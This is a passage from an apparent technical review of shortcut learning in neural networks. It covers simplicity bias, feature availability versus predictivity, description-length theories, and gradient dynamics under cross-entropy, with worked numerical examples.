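The suppression tests that Burgert and colleagues used to compare ImageNet networks' reliance on texture and shape have a similar problem. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that the loss of accuracy also depends on how badly the procedure damages the image. They estimated the damage by how much harder the categories became to separate using a fixed set of handcrafted image measurements. At similar levels of damage, blurring the texture reduced accuracy more than distorting the shape did in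 all five convolutional networks they tested. This suggests that the networks rely more on texture, the opposite of the earlier conclusion. But Jiang and colleagues also distorted the images smoothly instead of shuffling tiles, which may explain part of the reversal.

Results from a single network are unreliable because training from another random starting point can lead to a different solution. Scimeca and colleagues trained each network 10 times, and Hermann and Lampinen used 5 runs per condition in their experiments on bit lists. Worst-group accuracy needs repetition more than most measures. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues report a spread of 2.4 percentage points in worst-group accuracy and 0.1 in mean accuracy. The lowest of several noisy group accuracies also tends to underestimate the true worst-group accuracy, especially if the groups are small.

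Finally, the way experimenters choose a network can affect the result. If they train twenty versions and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy, they have selected against the shortcut, and the result no longer describes what ordinary training produces. If they use the test groups to make this choice, the accuracy they report will also be too high. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, virtually all methods for reducing reliance on spurious correlations use group-labelled data for tuning, including those that do not train on group labels. Hermann and Lampinen selected their image networks using validation images that kept the training correlation, so the selection did not favour either of the correlated factors.

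## Comparing factors that predict the label equally well

Networks trained on a diagonal training set of coloured dSprites images nearly always classify by colour. Scimeca and colleagues correlated colour, size, shape and orientation, with three values each. They trained a fully connected feedforward network with five hidden layers, a small convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer. They trained each design ten times from different random starting points, and the results varied little between runs.

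Unbiased accuracy for colour was close to 100% in all three networks. The feedforward network and the transformer scored 33.3% for each of the other factors, which is the score expected from using colour alone with three classes. ResNet20 also made some use of size, less of shape and least of orientation. When colour no longer predicted the label, size became the dominant factor and the others kept their order. The networks could therefore use size, but made little or no use of it when colour also predicted the label.

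Because such different designs agree, Scimeca and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends on the factors rather than the architecture. But all the networks were trained on the same drawings, in which any single lit pixel reveals the colour. Judging size requires something like a count of the lit pixels, and judging shape requires an outline. Judging orientation probably requires the outline and some knowledge of which shape it belongs to. The ranking may therefore not hold for other images.

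### Colour solutions in parameter space

A network with a million parameters corresponds to a point in a million-dimensional space. Some points in this space are solutions, where the loss on the diagonal training set is close to zero. Some solutions classify by colour and others by size, shape or orientation. Scimeca and colleagues argue that colour solutions take up much more of the space, so training is more likely to end at one of them.

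The researchers trained ResNet20 on every combination of factors, labelling the data by one factor at a time, to obtain solutions that rely on each factor, including colour.

Scimeca and colleagues first compared how flat the loss surface is around each solution. A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, which gives training more places to end. The surface was wide and flat around colour solutions, and narrower and steeper around orientation solutions. However, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) note in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that rescaling a network's parameters can turn a flat solution into a sharp one. In many networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it changes the steepness of the surface but none of the network's outputs. Flatness also did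 not match the networks' preferences when Scimeca and colleagues repeated the test on faces, where gender had the steepest surface although networks preferred it to age.

Next they estimated the size of each basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to a given kind of solution. They took a network that followed one factor, added random noise to its parameters, retrained it for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and checked which factor it then followed. The more noise it took to make the network switch factors, the larger the basin. Networks that had followed colour returned to it even after large amounts of noise, while those that had followed another factor switched to colour more often as the noise increased.

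The basins rank in the order colour, shape, size, orientation, but the networks preferred size to shape. Scimeca and colleagues say the order "largely" follows the preferences, but the exception is a problem for an argument based on volume. If basins were balls in a space of 100,000 dimensions, a radius 1% larger would make the volume more than 10⁴⁰⁰ times as large, and the networks would prefer shape to size every time.

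Real basins are not balls. Colour also still predicted the label during retraining, so the test measured how well each factor resisted being replaced by colour and may not compare size with shape. It also uses training to measure the basins, so it cannot independently explain why training favours colour.

Finally, the researchers connected pairs of solutions by a curved path along which the loss on the diagonal training set stays near zero. If the network classifies by colour at one end and by orientation at the other, it has to switch somewhere in between, and the switch was usually abrupt. On the path from colour to orientation, it came near the orientation end, so most of the solutions along the path were colour solutions. This fits the claim that colour solutions are more common, although one curve is a tiny sample of such a large space.

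### Complexity and random networks

Scimeca and colleagues' explanation for the abundance of colour solutions is that colour is simpler. They base this on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. The complexity of a factor is then the complexity of the simplest function f that assigns its labels almost without error:

K(factor) = min K(f), over all f with loss below δ,

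where δ is a small number. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so the researchers used a substitute. They trained versions of ResNet20 with different widths and counted the parameters of the smallest one that memorised the labels with a training error below 1%.

| Factor | Rank by preference | Rank by basin size | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
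| Size | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | over 273,000 |

The parameter counts put the factors in the same order as the networks' preferences. To connect complexity with abundance, Scimeca and colleagues use a bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues had applied to neural networks:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b).

P(f) is the probability that a network with randomly chosen parameters computes the function f, and K̃(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity. The constants a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. If a is 1, ten extra units of complexity lower the maximum probability about a thousandfold.

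Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the idea on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function came up. From these frequencies, they estimated that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The most probable functions were all simple, meaning that the list of each one's outputs could be compressed to a short description.

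The full argument is that colour is simple, that simple functions are common among random networks, and that training tends to find common functions.

### Weak points in the argument

The parameter counts are rough. Each is about four times the one before, or sixteen times for orientation, which suggests that the researchers doubled the network's width at each step. The counts also depend on training, since a network may be large enough to memorise the labels but fail because training doesn't find the right parameters. The measure therefore partly captures how easily networks learn a factor, which makes it less surprising that it predicts which factor they choose. None of the networks fully memorised the orientation labels, so orientation may come last simply because these networks are bad at recognising it.

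Marty and colleagues instead estimate complexity by prequential coding. The learner predicts each new label from the examples it has already seen, and the sum of its errors is the complexity estimate. A function that the learner can learn from a few examples gets a low estimate, however many parameters the network has. The estimate still depends on the learner, but not on which network widths the experimenter tried.

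Their theory also makes a clear prediction for diagonal training sets. It assumes that a learner minimises

complexity of the model + N × average cost of its errors,

where N is the number of training examples. If every factor predicts the label perfectly, the second term is zero for all of them, and the simplest factor should win however large the training set is.

The bound on P(f) is also too weak to support the argument, because it sets a maximum without implying that any simple function reaches it. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that the bound still holds when all functions are almost equally probable, so it does not by itself force an architecture to favour some functions over others. The evidence that real architectures favour simple functions comes from sampling experiments like the one with seven inputs.

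The bound also applies to only one function at a time. With three colours and three shapes, training fixes the answers for the three diagonal combinations and leaves six open, each with three possible answers. Even if the network treats all images of a combination alike, 3⁶ = 729 rules fit the training data. Only one of them always follows colour, and only one always follows shape. With all four factors, there are 78 open combinations and more than 10³⁷ rules. The colour rule has to be more probable than all the mixed rules combined, not just more probable than each one. This could be true if probability falls steeply enough with complexity, but the bound does not establish it.

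The last step, from random networks to trained ones, is the most contested. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls it the volume hypothesis, the idea that, apart from the loss, which networks gradient descent finds depends mainly on how much of the parameter space they occupy. Valle Pérez and colleagues state a version of this as an informal assumption that gradient descent samples the solutions almost uniformly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) argues that volume explains much of why networks work on new data, but accepts that gradient descent has other biases.

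In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested the hypothesis on networks whose parameters can take only two values. They used training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images of digits or clothing, and estimated how many parameter settings fit the training data at each level of test accuracy. Gradient descent's advantage over random choice generally shrank as the number of training images grew. This could reconcile two earlier findings they discuss. Peleg and Hein found that randomly drawn solutions did worse than trained ones with at most 32 examples, while Yang and colleagues found support for the volume hypothesis with much larger training sets.

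However, these tests provide little evidence about shortcuts because they measure accuracy on new images from the same source, where two procedures could reach the same accuracy while favouring different factors.

Training can also preserve or erase the effects of a network's random starting point. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and varied only the scale of the initial weights. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%, although every network fitted at least 99.5% of the training data. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, the range was only 4.3 percentage points. A well-tuned version of gradient descent eliminated the difference.

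We therefore cannot predict the outcome of training from a count of random networks without also accounting for the optimiser. Scimeca and colleagues' main result does not seem to depend on one particular optimiser, since they trained the feedforward network and ResNet20 with Adam and the transformer with gradient descent, and all three preferred colour. But they did not train the same architecture with both optimisers, so the optimiser's effect on less extreme preferences, such as size over shape, remains unclear. Explanations that follow a network through training do not rely on the volume hypothesis.

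### Digits above photographs

Shah and colleagues found an equally strong preference on MNIST-CIFAR, their dataset of images that each show a digit above a photograph. They trained four standard image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) on 50,000 of these images, and all four reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the photograph with one from a randomly chosen image did not change the networks' answers and barely changed their logits, while replacing the digit scrambled the logits.

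GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone, so an inability to classify the photographs does not explain why the networks ignored them. The digit and the photograph predict the label equally well in principle, but because of the remaining 4.6% error, a network can do better in practice with the digit. A preference for the digit therefore does not necessarily mean that simplicity matters for its own sake.

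Shah and colleagues' numeric datasets avoid this problem. In one of them, the simple factor and each of the 49 complex, five-band factors predict the label perfectly. Networks trained without the simple factor reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones, with the same number of examples. When the simple factor was included, networks relied on it exclusively, even when there were 249 complex factors.

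The networks relied on the simplest available factor even when it was not very simple. In another dataset, the simplest factor had five bands and all the others had seven, and the networks used only the one with five.

The outcome is odd because averaging all the factors would make a classifier more robust, since an attacker would have to alter many of them at once. Shah and colleagues prove for a simplified version of the data that gradient descent leads a network with one hidden layer to rely almost entirely on the simple factor. The proof covers gradient descent itself, so it does not need to assume that training resembles random choice, but it applies only to a small class of networks and one artificial dataset.

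### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen suggest another reason why a network favours one of two equally predictive factors. They correlated shape perfectly with colour in one dataset and with texture in another, using seven values of each factor. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, then used linear probes to test which factors were decodable from the trained networks.

Colour was much easier to decode than shape when both predicted the label, and shape was easier to decode than texture. In some layers of AlexNet, training with colour as an alternative made shape harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network, although shape predicted every label. A network that relied on shape would be unlikely to lose information about it, though decodability does not prove that a network uses a feature.

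The untrained networks already had the same order, with colour easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. Training may therefore strengthen whichever factor is easiest to decode from the randomly initialised network. This explanation does not require counting solutions or measuring Kolmogorov complexity. A preference for colour fits both this explanation and one based on simplicity, because colour needs few parameters and is easy to decode before training. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a factor that is simple but hard to decode from an untrained network, or the reverse.

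Texture can also beat shape. In an experiment from *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), a small convolutional network and a small vision transformer learned to name four shapes, which usually appeared with matching textures. When shape and texture disagreed, the convolutional network chose the texture in 87.9% of cases and the shape in 5.6%. The transformer chose the texture in 93.7% and the shape in 3.8%. The labels always followed shape, so better prediction cannot explain the preference for texture. The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two studies drew their shapes and textures differently. A texture can be a coarse pattern that a network can recognise from a few pixels or a fine one that it can barely detect, so a ranking of factors applies only to the particular shapes and textures tested.

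### People and networks learning the same task

People also tend to learn simple rules first. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, asked 207 people to sort drawings of bugs into "good" and "bad". The eight bugs varied in body pattern, antennae and wings, with two versions of each. One factor, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the eight. The participants had 240 attempts with feedback and then took a test without it. The researchers also trained one small network per participant on the same sequence of examples that participant saw.

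The best single factor in this task predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, while each of the other two was no better than chance on its own. A perfect score required all three. The study therefore compares a simple but imperfect rule with a complex and perfect one, and does not test which of several equally predictive factors a learner prefers.

Among the 63 people who saw rules and exceptions mixed at random, 47.6% were following the simple rule by the third of five blocks, and 25.4% had also learned the exceptions. Early in training, both people's and networks' accuracy on the exceptions fell to about 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so many of them must have been applying the simple rule where it did not work. Reaction times support this. In the first two blocks, people answered about as quickly for the exceptions as for the other bugs, as expected if they were ignoring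 the other two factors. From the third block on, they took about 8% to 11% longer on the exceptions.

By the final test, 44.4% of these people and 41.3% of the matching networks had learned the rule with its exceptions. These figures are close partly because Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random answers to match people's average learning curves. Starting with the simple rule and gradually adding exceptions raised the share that learned both to 65.3% of people and 51.4% of networks. This effect of the order of examples depended less on the tuning, since it improved the networks' accuracy on the exceptions in 34 of the 35 combinations of learning rate and noise that the researchers tried.

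The networks received each bug as three numbers, so no factor was easier to detect than another. Their early errors therefore reflect a bias toward simple rules rather than conspicuous properties. People and networks can share this bias and still classify images differently, as they did with the cat with elephant skin, because the factors that are easy for people to extract may not be easy for networks to extract.

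Previous experience also affects how strongly people hold on to a simple rule. In a second experiment with 1,027 people, Rubruck and colleagues first had some practise a one-factor rule and others a rule that combined two factors. The one-factor group had relatively more trouble with the exceptions in the next task and benefited more from seeing the examples in order of difficulty. The networks showed the same pattern, but only when practice could change their internal representations. When the researchers froze the hidden layer and trained only the output, the kind of practice made no difference to how much the ordering helped.

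## Varying predictivity, availability and the amount of data

In a diagonal training set, every factor predicts the label perfectly. In most real data, some factors predict it better than others, and a network may still rely on a less predictive factor because it is easier to extract. Studying this trade-off requires setting predictivity and availability separately. The amount of training data also matters, because a network that relies on a shortcut factor after a thousand examples may no longer rely on it after a hundred thousand.

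### A generator with two factors

For each example, the generator that Hermann and colleagues built first picks a class y, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability. It then draws a number z_s for the shortcut factor and a number z_c for the core factor from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution:

z_s has mean y × μ_s and variance 1

z_c has mean y × μ_c and variance 1

the covariance of z_s and z_c within a class is σ

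The sign of either number is a guess at the class. A larger μ moves the two classes further apart, so the guess is right more often. The predictivity ρ of a factor is therefore

ρ = Φ(μ),

where Φ(μ) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean μ and variance 1 is positive. A predictivity of 0.9 requires a μ of 1.28, and a predictivity of 0.85 requires 1.04. If μ is 0, the factor is no better than a coin toss.

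The network never receives these two numbers directly. The generator assigns each factor a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, w_s or w_c, and adds up the results:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

The multipliers α_s and α_c set the first kind of availability, which Hermann and colleagues call amplification. If α_s is 64 times α_c, the shortcut factor causes nearly all the variation in the input. No noise hides the core factor, so a classifier could still recover it by giving its direction a weight 64 times as large. Amplification represents anything that makes a factor take up more of the input, such as repeating it in many places or widening its range of values.

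The second kind of availability is nesting, in which the generator passes a factor through one or more layers of a random network before adding it to the input. The layers preserve the information, but the trained network has to undo them to recover the factor, and every extra layer makes this harder.

### How much reliance is correct

The best possible classifier for these data computes a weighted sum of z_s and z_c and answers with its sign. With variances of 1, the weights are proportional to

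weight on shortcut = μ_s − σμ_c

weight on core = μ_c − σμ_s

Suppose the core factor has a predictivity of 0.9, the shortcut factor has a predictivity of 0.85, and the covariance is 0.6. The weights are then 1.04 − 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.27 for the shortcut factor and 1.28 − 0.6 × 1.04 = 0.66 for the core factor, a ratio of about 0.4. A network that used only the core factor would be right 90% of the time, slightly less than the 90.7% achieved by the best combination of the two.

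Because of the covariance, when z_c is misleadingly low for its class, z_s tends to be low as well, so the shortcut factor is a poor check on the core factor. Without the covariance, the ratio of the weights would be 0.81. With it, the optimal weight on the shortcut factor falls to zero when that factor's predictivity is about 0.78. Below that, the weight is negative, because the shortcut factor is then more useful for cancelling the error the two factors share than as evidence about the class.

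To compare a trained network with this optimum, Hermann and colleagues test it on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c, spread evenly over the range of both. If the network's answer ŷ is −1 or +1 on each of the n grid points, its reliance on the shortcut factor is

reliance = (1/n) × ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| ).

(The paper prints 2/n, which gives the same values if the answers are coded as 0 and 1.) A network that always follows the shortcut factor scores +1, one that always follows the core factor scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0. The shortcut bias is the difference from the optimal classifier:

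shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

In the example above, the optimal classifier's reliance is about −0.7. A positive shortcut bias therefore means that the network uses the shortcut factor more than is optimal, but not necessarily more than it uses the core factor. Hermann and colleagues report a bias of 0.53 for one network whose decision boundary they plot. With the predictivities in the example, a network with that bias would still use the core factor slightly more than the shortcut factor. When both factors have the same predictivity, the optimal reliance is 0, and any positive bias means that the network uses the shortcut factor more than the core factor.

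### What raises the shortcut bias

Most of these experiments used a fully connected network with eight layers of 128 units, trained on 3,200 examples. The researchers held the core factor's predictivity at 0.9 and the covariance at 0.6, and averaged the results over ten runs.

When both factors had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks preferred whichever was more amplified. With enough amplification, they also favoured a shortcut factor that was less predictive than the core factor, so availability can override predictivity. The result also held at covariances of 0.4 and 0.8.

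Nesting had a similar effect. When both factors had the same amplification but the core factor passed through additional random layers, the networks over-relied on the less deeply nested factor. This experiment used only three runs per condition.

The bias also depended on the architecture. On a fixed dataset, with a shortcut factor that was amplified 64 times and had a predictivity of 0.85, the bias was larger in deeper networks and in networks with a nonlinear activation function, which is the operation a unit applies to its summed input. Hermann and colleagues compared linear units, which pass their input on unchanged, with two nonlinear kinds: ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Networks made only of linear units had little bias, even when the shortcut factor was much more available. The researchers also prove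 a version of this difference between linear and nonlinear networks for very wide networks with one hidden layer.

The finding about linear networks follows from the experimental setup. A linear network can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it has. Hermann and colleagues trained their networks to minimise the squared error, and for two equally common classes, the weighted sum with the lowest squared error is the one found by linear discriminant analysis, which they also used to fit the optimal classifier. A linear network that trains for long enough must therefore converge to the optimal classifier. The finding about nonlinear networks is more informative because they could represent the same weighted sum but learn a different solution.

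Linear networks can also over-rely on a shortcut when the data have a different form. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse data that fall into several clusters per class. In the large clusters the shortcut factor agrees with the label, and in the small ones it does not. If the cluster means are at right angles to each other, a linear network trained on the squared error gives the direction of cluster k a weight of size

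π_k m_k / (v + π_k m_k²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the examples, m_k the distance of its mean from the origin, and v the average variance within clusters.

In one case, two clusters contain 45% of the examples each and two contain 5% each, all of them three units from the origin. With a variance of 1, the directions of the large clusters get about 2.6 times as much weight as those of the small ones. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are almost equal. The imbalance thus comes from unequal cluster sizes combined with scatter within the clusters. Lim and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small ReLU network, whose decision boundary tilted towards the larger clusters only when the clusters were spread out.

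These results are consistent. Hermann and colleagues' data have one Gaussian cloud per class, for which minimising the squared error gives the best classifier. With several clusters per class, minimising the squared error can give a rule that classifies most examples correctly but gets the rare ones wrong. A linear network therefore avoids amplification, but it can still fail on rare examples when the shortcut factor predicts the label for nearly all of the training set.

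### Large and small objects

The simplest way to amplify a factor in an image is to make it larger. Hermann and colleagues turned their two numbers into pictures of a circle and a square, placed at random without overlapping. z_s set the colour of the circle and z_c set the colour of the square. Because both factors were colours, a network could not favour one on the grounds that colour is easier than shape. They then varied the circle's area from one to five times a base size of 400 pixels.

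When both factors had a predictivity of 0.9, the shortcut bias of a ResNet-18 grew with the size of the circle. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network over-relied on the circle even if it predicted the label less well than the square did. Both objects were small, with the circle covering about 3% of the image and the square about 0.8%. One likely reason for the effect of size is that a ResNet averages its activations over the whole image before the last layer, so an object that covers more positions contributes more to the average.

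The experiment builds on *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (Wolff and Wolff, 2022). Wolff and Wolff paired ten features (three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles) in all 45 possible ways. They divided the pairs into nine datasets of five classes each, so that every feature appeared exactly once per dataset. If the first class contained a plus sign and a blue circle, for example, both predicted it equally well. They trained ResNet-18s on these datasets and tested them on images that combined features from different classes. They scored each feature by how often the network assigned images containing it to that feature's class.

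The score rose roughly linearly with the number of pixels in the feature. To check whether the kind of feature was responsible, the researchers made the largest features small and the smallest ones large, and the order of preference reversed. Among features of similar size, they found no preference for colour, shape or texture. A feature's score also fell when its hue varied from image to image, when it was made to look more like another class's feature, and when it was left out of some of the training images.

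Pixel count cannot explain the strong preference for colour that Scimeca and colleagues found in coloured dSprites, because colour and shape there belong to the same object and occupy the same pixels. They differ in that a single pixel shows the colour but not the shape. This does not contradict Wolff and Wolff's result, because their features are separate objects, and enlarging one helps the network whatever kind of feature it is. Pixel count contributes to availability and may dominate when the features are otherwise similarly easy, but it is not a general measure of availability.

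Wolff and Wolff also applied the idea to the hybrid images that Geirhos and colleagues used to compare shape and texture, in which the texture fills the background too. Among the original hybrids that a ResNet-50 classified by either shape or texture, it classified 21.4% by shape. This share rose to 66.3% when Wolff and Wolff covered the background in white, and to 87.7% when they also shrank the object to half its size. Shrinking an object removes texture faster than outline, because area falls with the square of the size. The apparent texture bias in these hybrids depends heavily on how much of the image the texture fills.

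Availability can also be estimated from the network. Lim and colleagues score a factor by how closely the labels it gives match the patterns the network learns fastest. They tested the score on MNIST by adding a small corner patch to 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 and 5% of the others. Enlarging the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels raised its availability score, although the patch predicted the label no better than before.

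### A price for every rule

Hermann and colleagues kept the number of training examples fixed. Marty and colleagues use a theory of data compression to explain how increasing that number changes which factor a network relies on.

Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the training images, but only the sender has the labels. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. One way is to send a model that predicts labels from images and then send whatever is needed to correct its predictions. If the model gives the right label a probability p, that label costs −log₂ p bits. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, a coin toss costs one bit, and a confident mistake costs a lot. Even the best possible model needs some bits if the labels are partly random. This part is the same for every model, so the comparison depends on

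total cost = bits for the model + N × excess bits per example,

where N is the number of training examples and the excess is what the model needs beyond the best possible one. The principle of choosing the model with the lowest total is known as minimum description length. Marty and colleagues assume that a trained network behaves as if it had made this choice.

A simple shortcut is cheap to describe but costs something on every example. Suppose that a rule based on the shortcut factor takes 200 bits and has an excess of 0.40 bits per example, while a rule based on the core factor takes 5,000 bits and has an excess of 0.10. They cost the same when

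200 + 0.40N = 5,000 + 0.10N,

which gives N = 4,800/0.30 = 16,000. With fewer examples, the shortcut is cheaper. With more, its errors add up to more than the extra cost of describing the core factor, and the theory predicts a switch.

More data therefore help against this kind of shortcut. They can also do harm if a third rule is available that is even more accurate on the training data but uses an unreliable factor. A network might, for instance, learn to recognise the hospital from details of an X-ray scan and combine this with the hospital's usual rate of pneumonia. Say that such a rule takes 20,000 bits and has an excess of only 0.02. It becomes cheaper than the core rule at 15,000/0.08 = 187,500 examples:

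| Training examples | Shortcut rule | Core rule | Complex unreliable rule | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 5,100 | 20,020 | shortcut |
| 50,000 | 20,200 | 10,000 | 21,000 | core |
| 500,000 | 200,200 | 55,000 | 30,000 | complex unreliable |

In this example, the network relies on the core factor only between 16,000 and 187,500 examples. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of data can act as regularisation, because it keeps the total description length of a complex but unreliable rule too high. There may also be no range in which the network relies on the core factor. If the third rule took fewer than 6,280 bits, it would replace the shortcut at a smaller amount of data than the core rule would need to do so, and the core rule would not give the shortest total description at any amount of data.

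The number of bits needed to encode a rule also depends on what the network has already learned. If earlier training on other images had reduced this number from 5,000 to 1,000 for the core rule, the first switch would come at about 2,700 examples instead of 16,000. Marty and colleagues suggest this as a reason pretraining helps, but they did not test it.

### Estimating the bits in a network

Counting the parameters would greatly overstate how many bits it takes to describe a network. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) point out that storing the weights of a million-parameter network in the usual way takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as sending all the labels of the CIFAR-10 training set directly.

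Prequential coding transmits the labels without sending the network's weights. The sender and receiver agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a random starting point. The sender transmits the first few labels uncompressed. Both sides then train the same network on these labels and use it to encode and decode the next batch. They retrain it on all the labels sent so far before each new batch. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and can train the final network without a further message. Blier and Ollivier found that the 60,000 training labels of MNIST, which take 199,000 bits if every digit is treated as equally likely, take 4,100 bits with prequential coding, including the bits needed to convey the model.

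Marty and colleagues isolate the model's share by subtracting the bits that the fully trained network would have needed for the same labels. Suppose a network needs 1 bit per label for the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 100 and 0.1 bits from then on. The estimated description length is the excess over 0.1 bits per label, which is 100 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.4 = 130 bits. A network that needed ten times as many examples to reach each level would get an estimate of 1,300 bits.

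The subtraction is a heuristic, because the message encodes only the labels, not the model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which uses the same estimate for a related measure of information, describes it as useful for crude estimates but not rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) partly justifies it by proving that, on average, the excess is at least the description length of the trained parameters, as long as the network fits its training labels well without memorising them too specifically. This description length is relative to the range of parameters that the training procedure tends to produce.

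So the estimate is an upper limit and may be too high. It can also fail. Yang and colleagues tested 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and found three with a negative excess, which cannot be a description length. All three had fitted their training data badly. The theorem uses the final network's loss on its training labels, whereas Marty and colleagues in practice use its loss on unseen examples, so the theorem supports their general approach more than their exact numbers.

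### The test on coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested their theory on two versions of the watermarked coloured digits described earlier. The digit is the core factor, the colour code differs between two environments, and the watermark indicates which environment an image comes from.

In the first setting, the digit always gives the right label, colour gives it 75% of the time, and the watermark is absent. A rule based on colour therefore assigns a probability of 75% to the label that matches the colour. Encoding the true label takes 0.42 bits when it matches the colour and 2 bits when it doesn't, so the colour rule needs an average of 0.81 bits more per example than a rule based on the digit. If recognising digits took 2,000 bits more than recognising colours, the theory would predict a switch from colour to digit at about 2,500 training images.

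In the second version, the two environments are equally common, so colour alone does not help predict the label. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, which limits a rule based on the digit to 85% accuracy and gives it an excess of 0.61 bits. Colour and watermark together give the label exactly, but using them requires memorising 100 patterns. The theory predicts that networks will rely on the digit when there are few examples and on the watermark once there are enough to make memorising the patterns worthwhile.

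To turn this into a numerical prediction, the researchers first trained networks on images in which they had shuffled everything except one source of information. They used prequential coding to estimate each network's description length, and they estimated its loss per example on images from the original mixture. They also included networks trained on fewer examples, which had learned a factor only roughly.

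The rough versions can change the prediction considerably. In the example with 200 and 5,000 bits, suppose there is also a rough version of the core rule that takes 1,000 bits and has an excess of 0.25. It needs fewer total bits than the shortcut after about 5,300 examples, so the switch to the core factor comes well before 16,000 examples.

Next, the researchers trained ordinary networks on the full images with different numbers of examples, averaging ten runs for small training sets and three for larger ones. They measured reliance on each factor by shuffling only that factor, and counted a switch when shuffling the new factor began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

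The networks switched from one factor to another in the predicted order. In the first version they relied on colour and then on the digit, and in the second on the digit and then on the watermark. The switches also moved as expected when the data changed. The networks stopped relying on colour sooner when it predicted the label less well. They stopped relying on the digit sooner when more labels were flipped, and later when there were more watermark patterns. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed numbers of examples at the switch had a correlation of 0.976.

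The points lie close to the line on which prediction and observation are equal. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, which could be high even if all the predictions were wrong by the same factor, and which pools two versions of the task that may switch at very different dataset sizes. The main reservation is that the theory estimates complexity from how quickly the same kind of network learns each factor on its own. The experiment therefore shows that learning curves for separate factors predict which factor a network will use when all of them are present. That is useful, but it does not explain why colour is quicker to learn than a digit, or why training, which only reduces the loss, leads to the shortest description.

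Marty and colleagues name several limits of their study. Their candidate rules each use a separate set of factors, some of which predict the label perfectly. In real tasks, many factors predict the label partially and interact, and the rule a network favors may combine them. Such combined rules could also explain why their networks switched gradually instead of abruptly. Because each point on a learning curve requires training a new network from scratch, they used only small fully connected networks with two hidden layers and images of 32 × 32 pixels.

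The theory also makes a prediction about Hermann and colleagues' generator that neither group has tested. Amplifying a factor barely changes the length of the shortest program that computes it, but may well reduce the number of examples a network needs to learn it, which would make the factor simpler under prequential coding. If so, the network should rely less on an amplified but less predictive shortcut factor as the training set grows beyond 3,200 examples. If the shortcut bias stayed the same however many examples the network saw, availability would have to affect learning in some way that the code length of each rule does not capture.

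## Following the shortcut through training

Training only changes each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. It does not compare the lengths of rules, so the reason networks come to rely on a shortcut factor should be visible in the individual updates. Several theories try to explain this reliance in terms of those updates.

Most of them start from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With two classes labelled −1 and +1, the network outputs a score f(x), and the margin m = y f(x) is positive if the answer is right and large if it is also confident. The loss on one example, and the strength with which that example pulls on its score, are

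loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

pull = 1/(1 + e^m)

An untrained network has margins near 0, so each example has a loss of about 0.69 and a pull of 0.5. At a margin of 3, the loss and the pull are both about 0.05.

Suppose the core factor gives the right label for all 1,000 examples, while the shortcut factor gives the right label for 900 (the majority) and the wrong one for the other 100 (the minority). At the start of training, each example pushes on a factor's weight with a strength of 0.5. All 1,000 examples push the core factor's weight up, for a total of 500. The majority pushes the shortcut factor's weight up with a strength of 450 and the minority pushes it down with a strength of 50, for a net push of 400. But if the shortcut factor is twice as large in the input, its net push doubles to 800, and the network learns it first.

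A network that uses only the shortcut factor stops strengthening it when the two groups pull equally hard. This happens at a margin of 2.2 for the majority and −2.2 for the minority. Each majority example then pulls with a strength of 0.1 and each minority example with 0.9, so both groups total 90. The push on the core factor has fallen from 500 to 180. With fewer exceptions, it falls further:

| Minority share | Majority margin when the shortcut stops growing | Push on the core factor, relative to the start |
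|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 36% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 4% |
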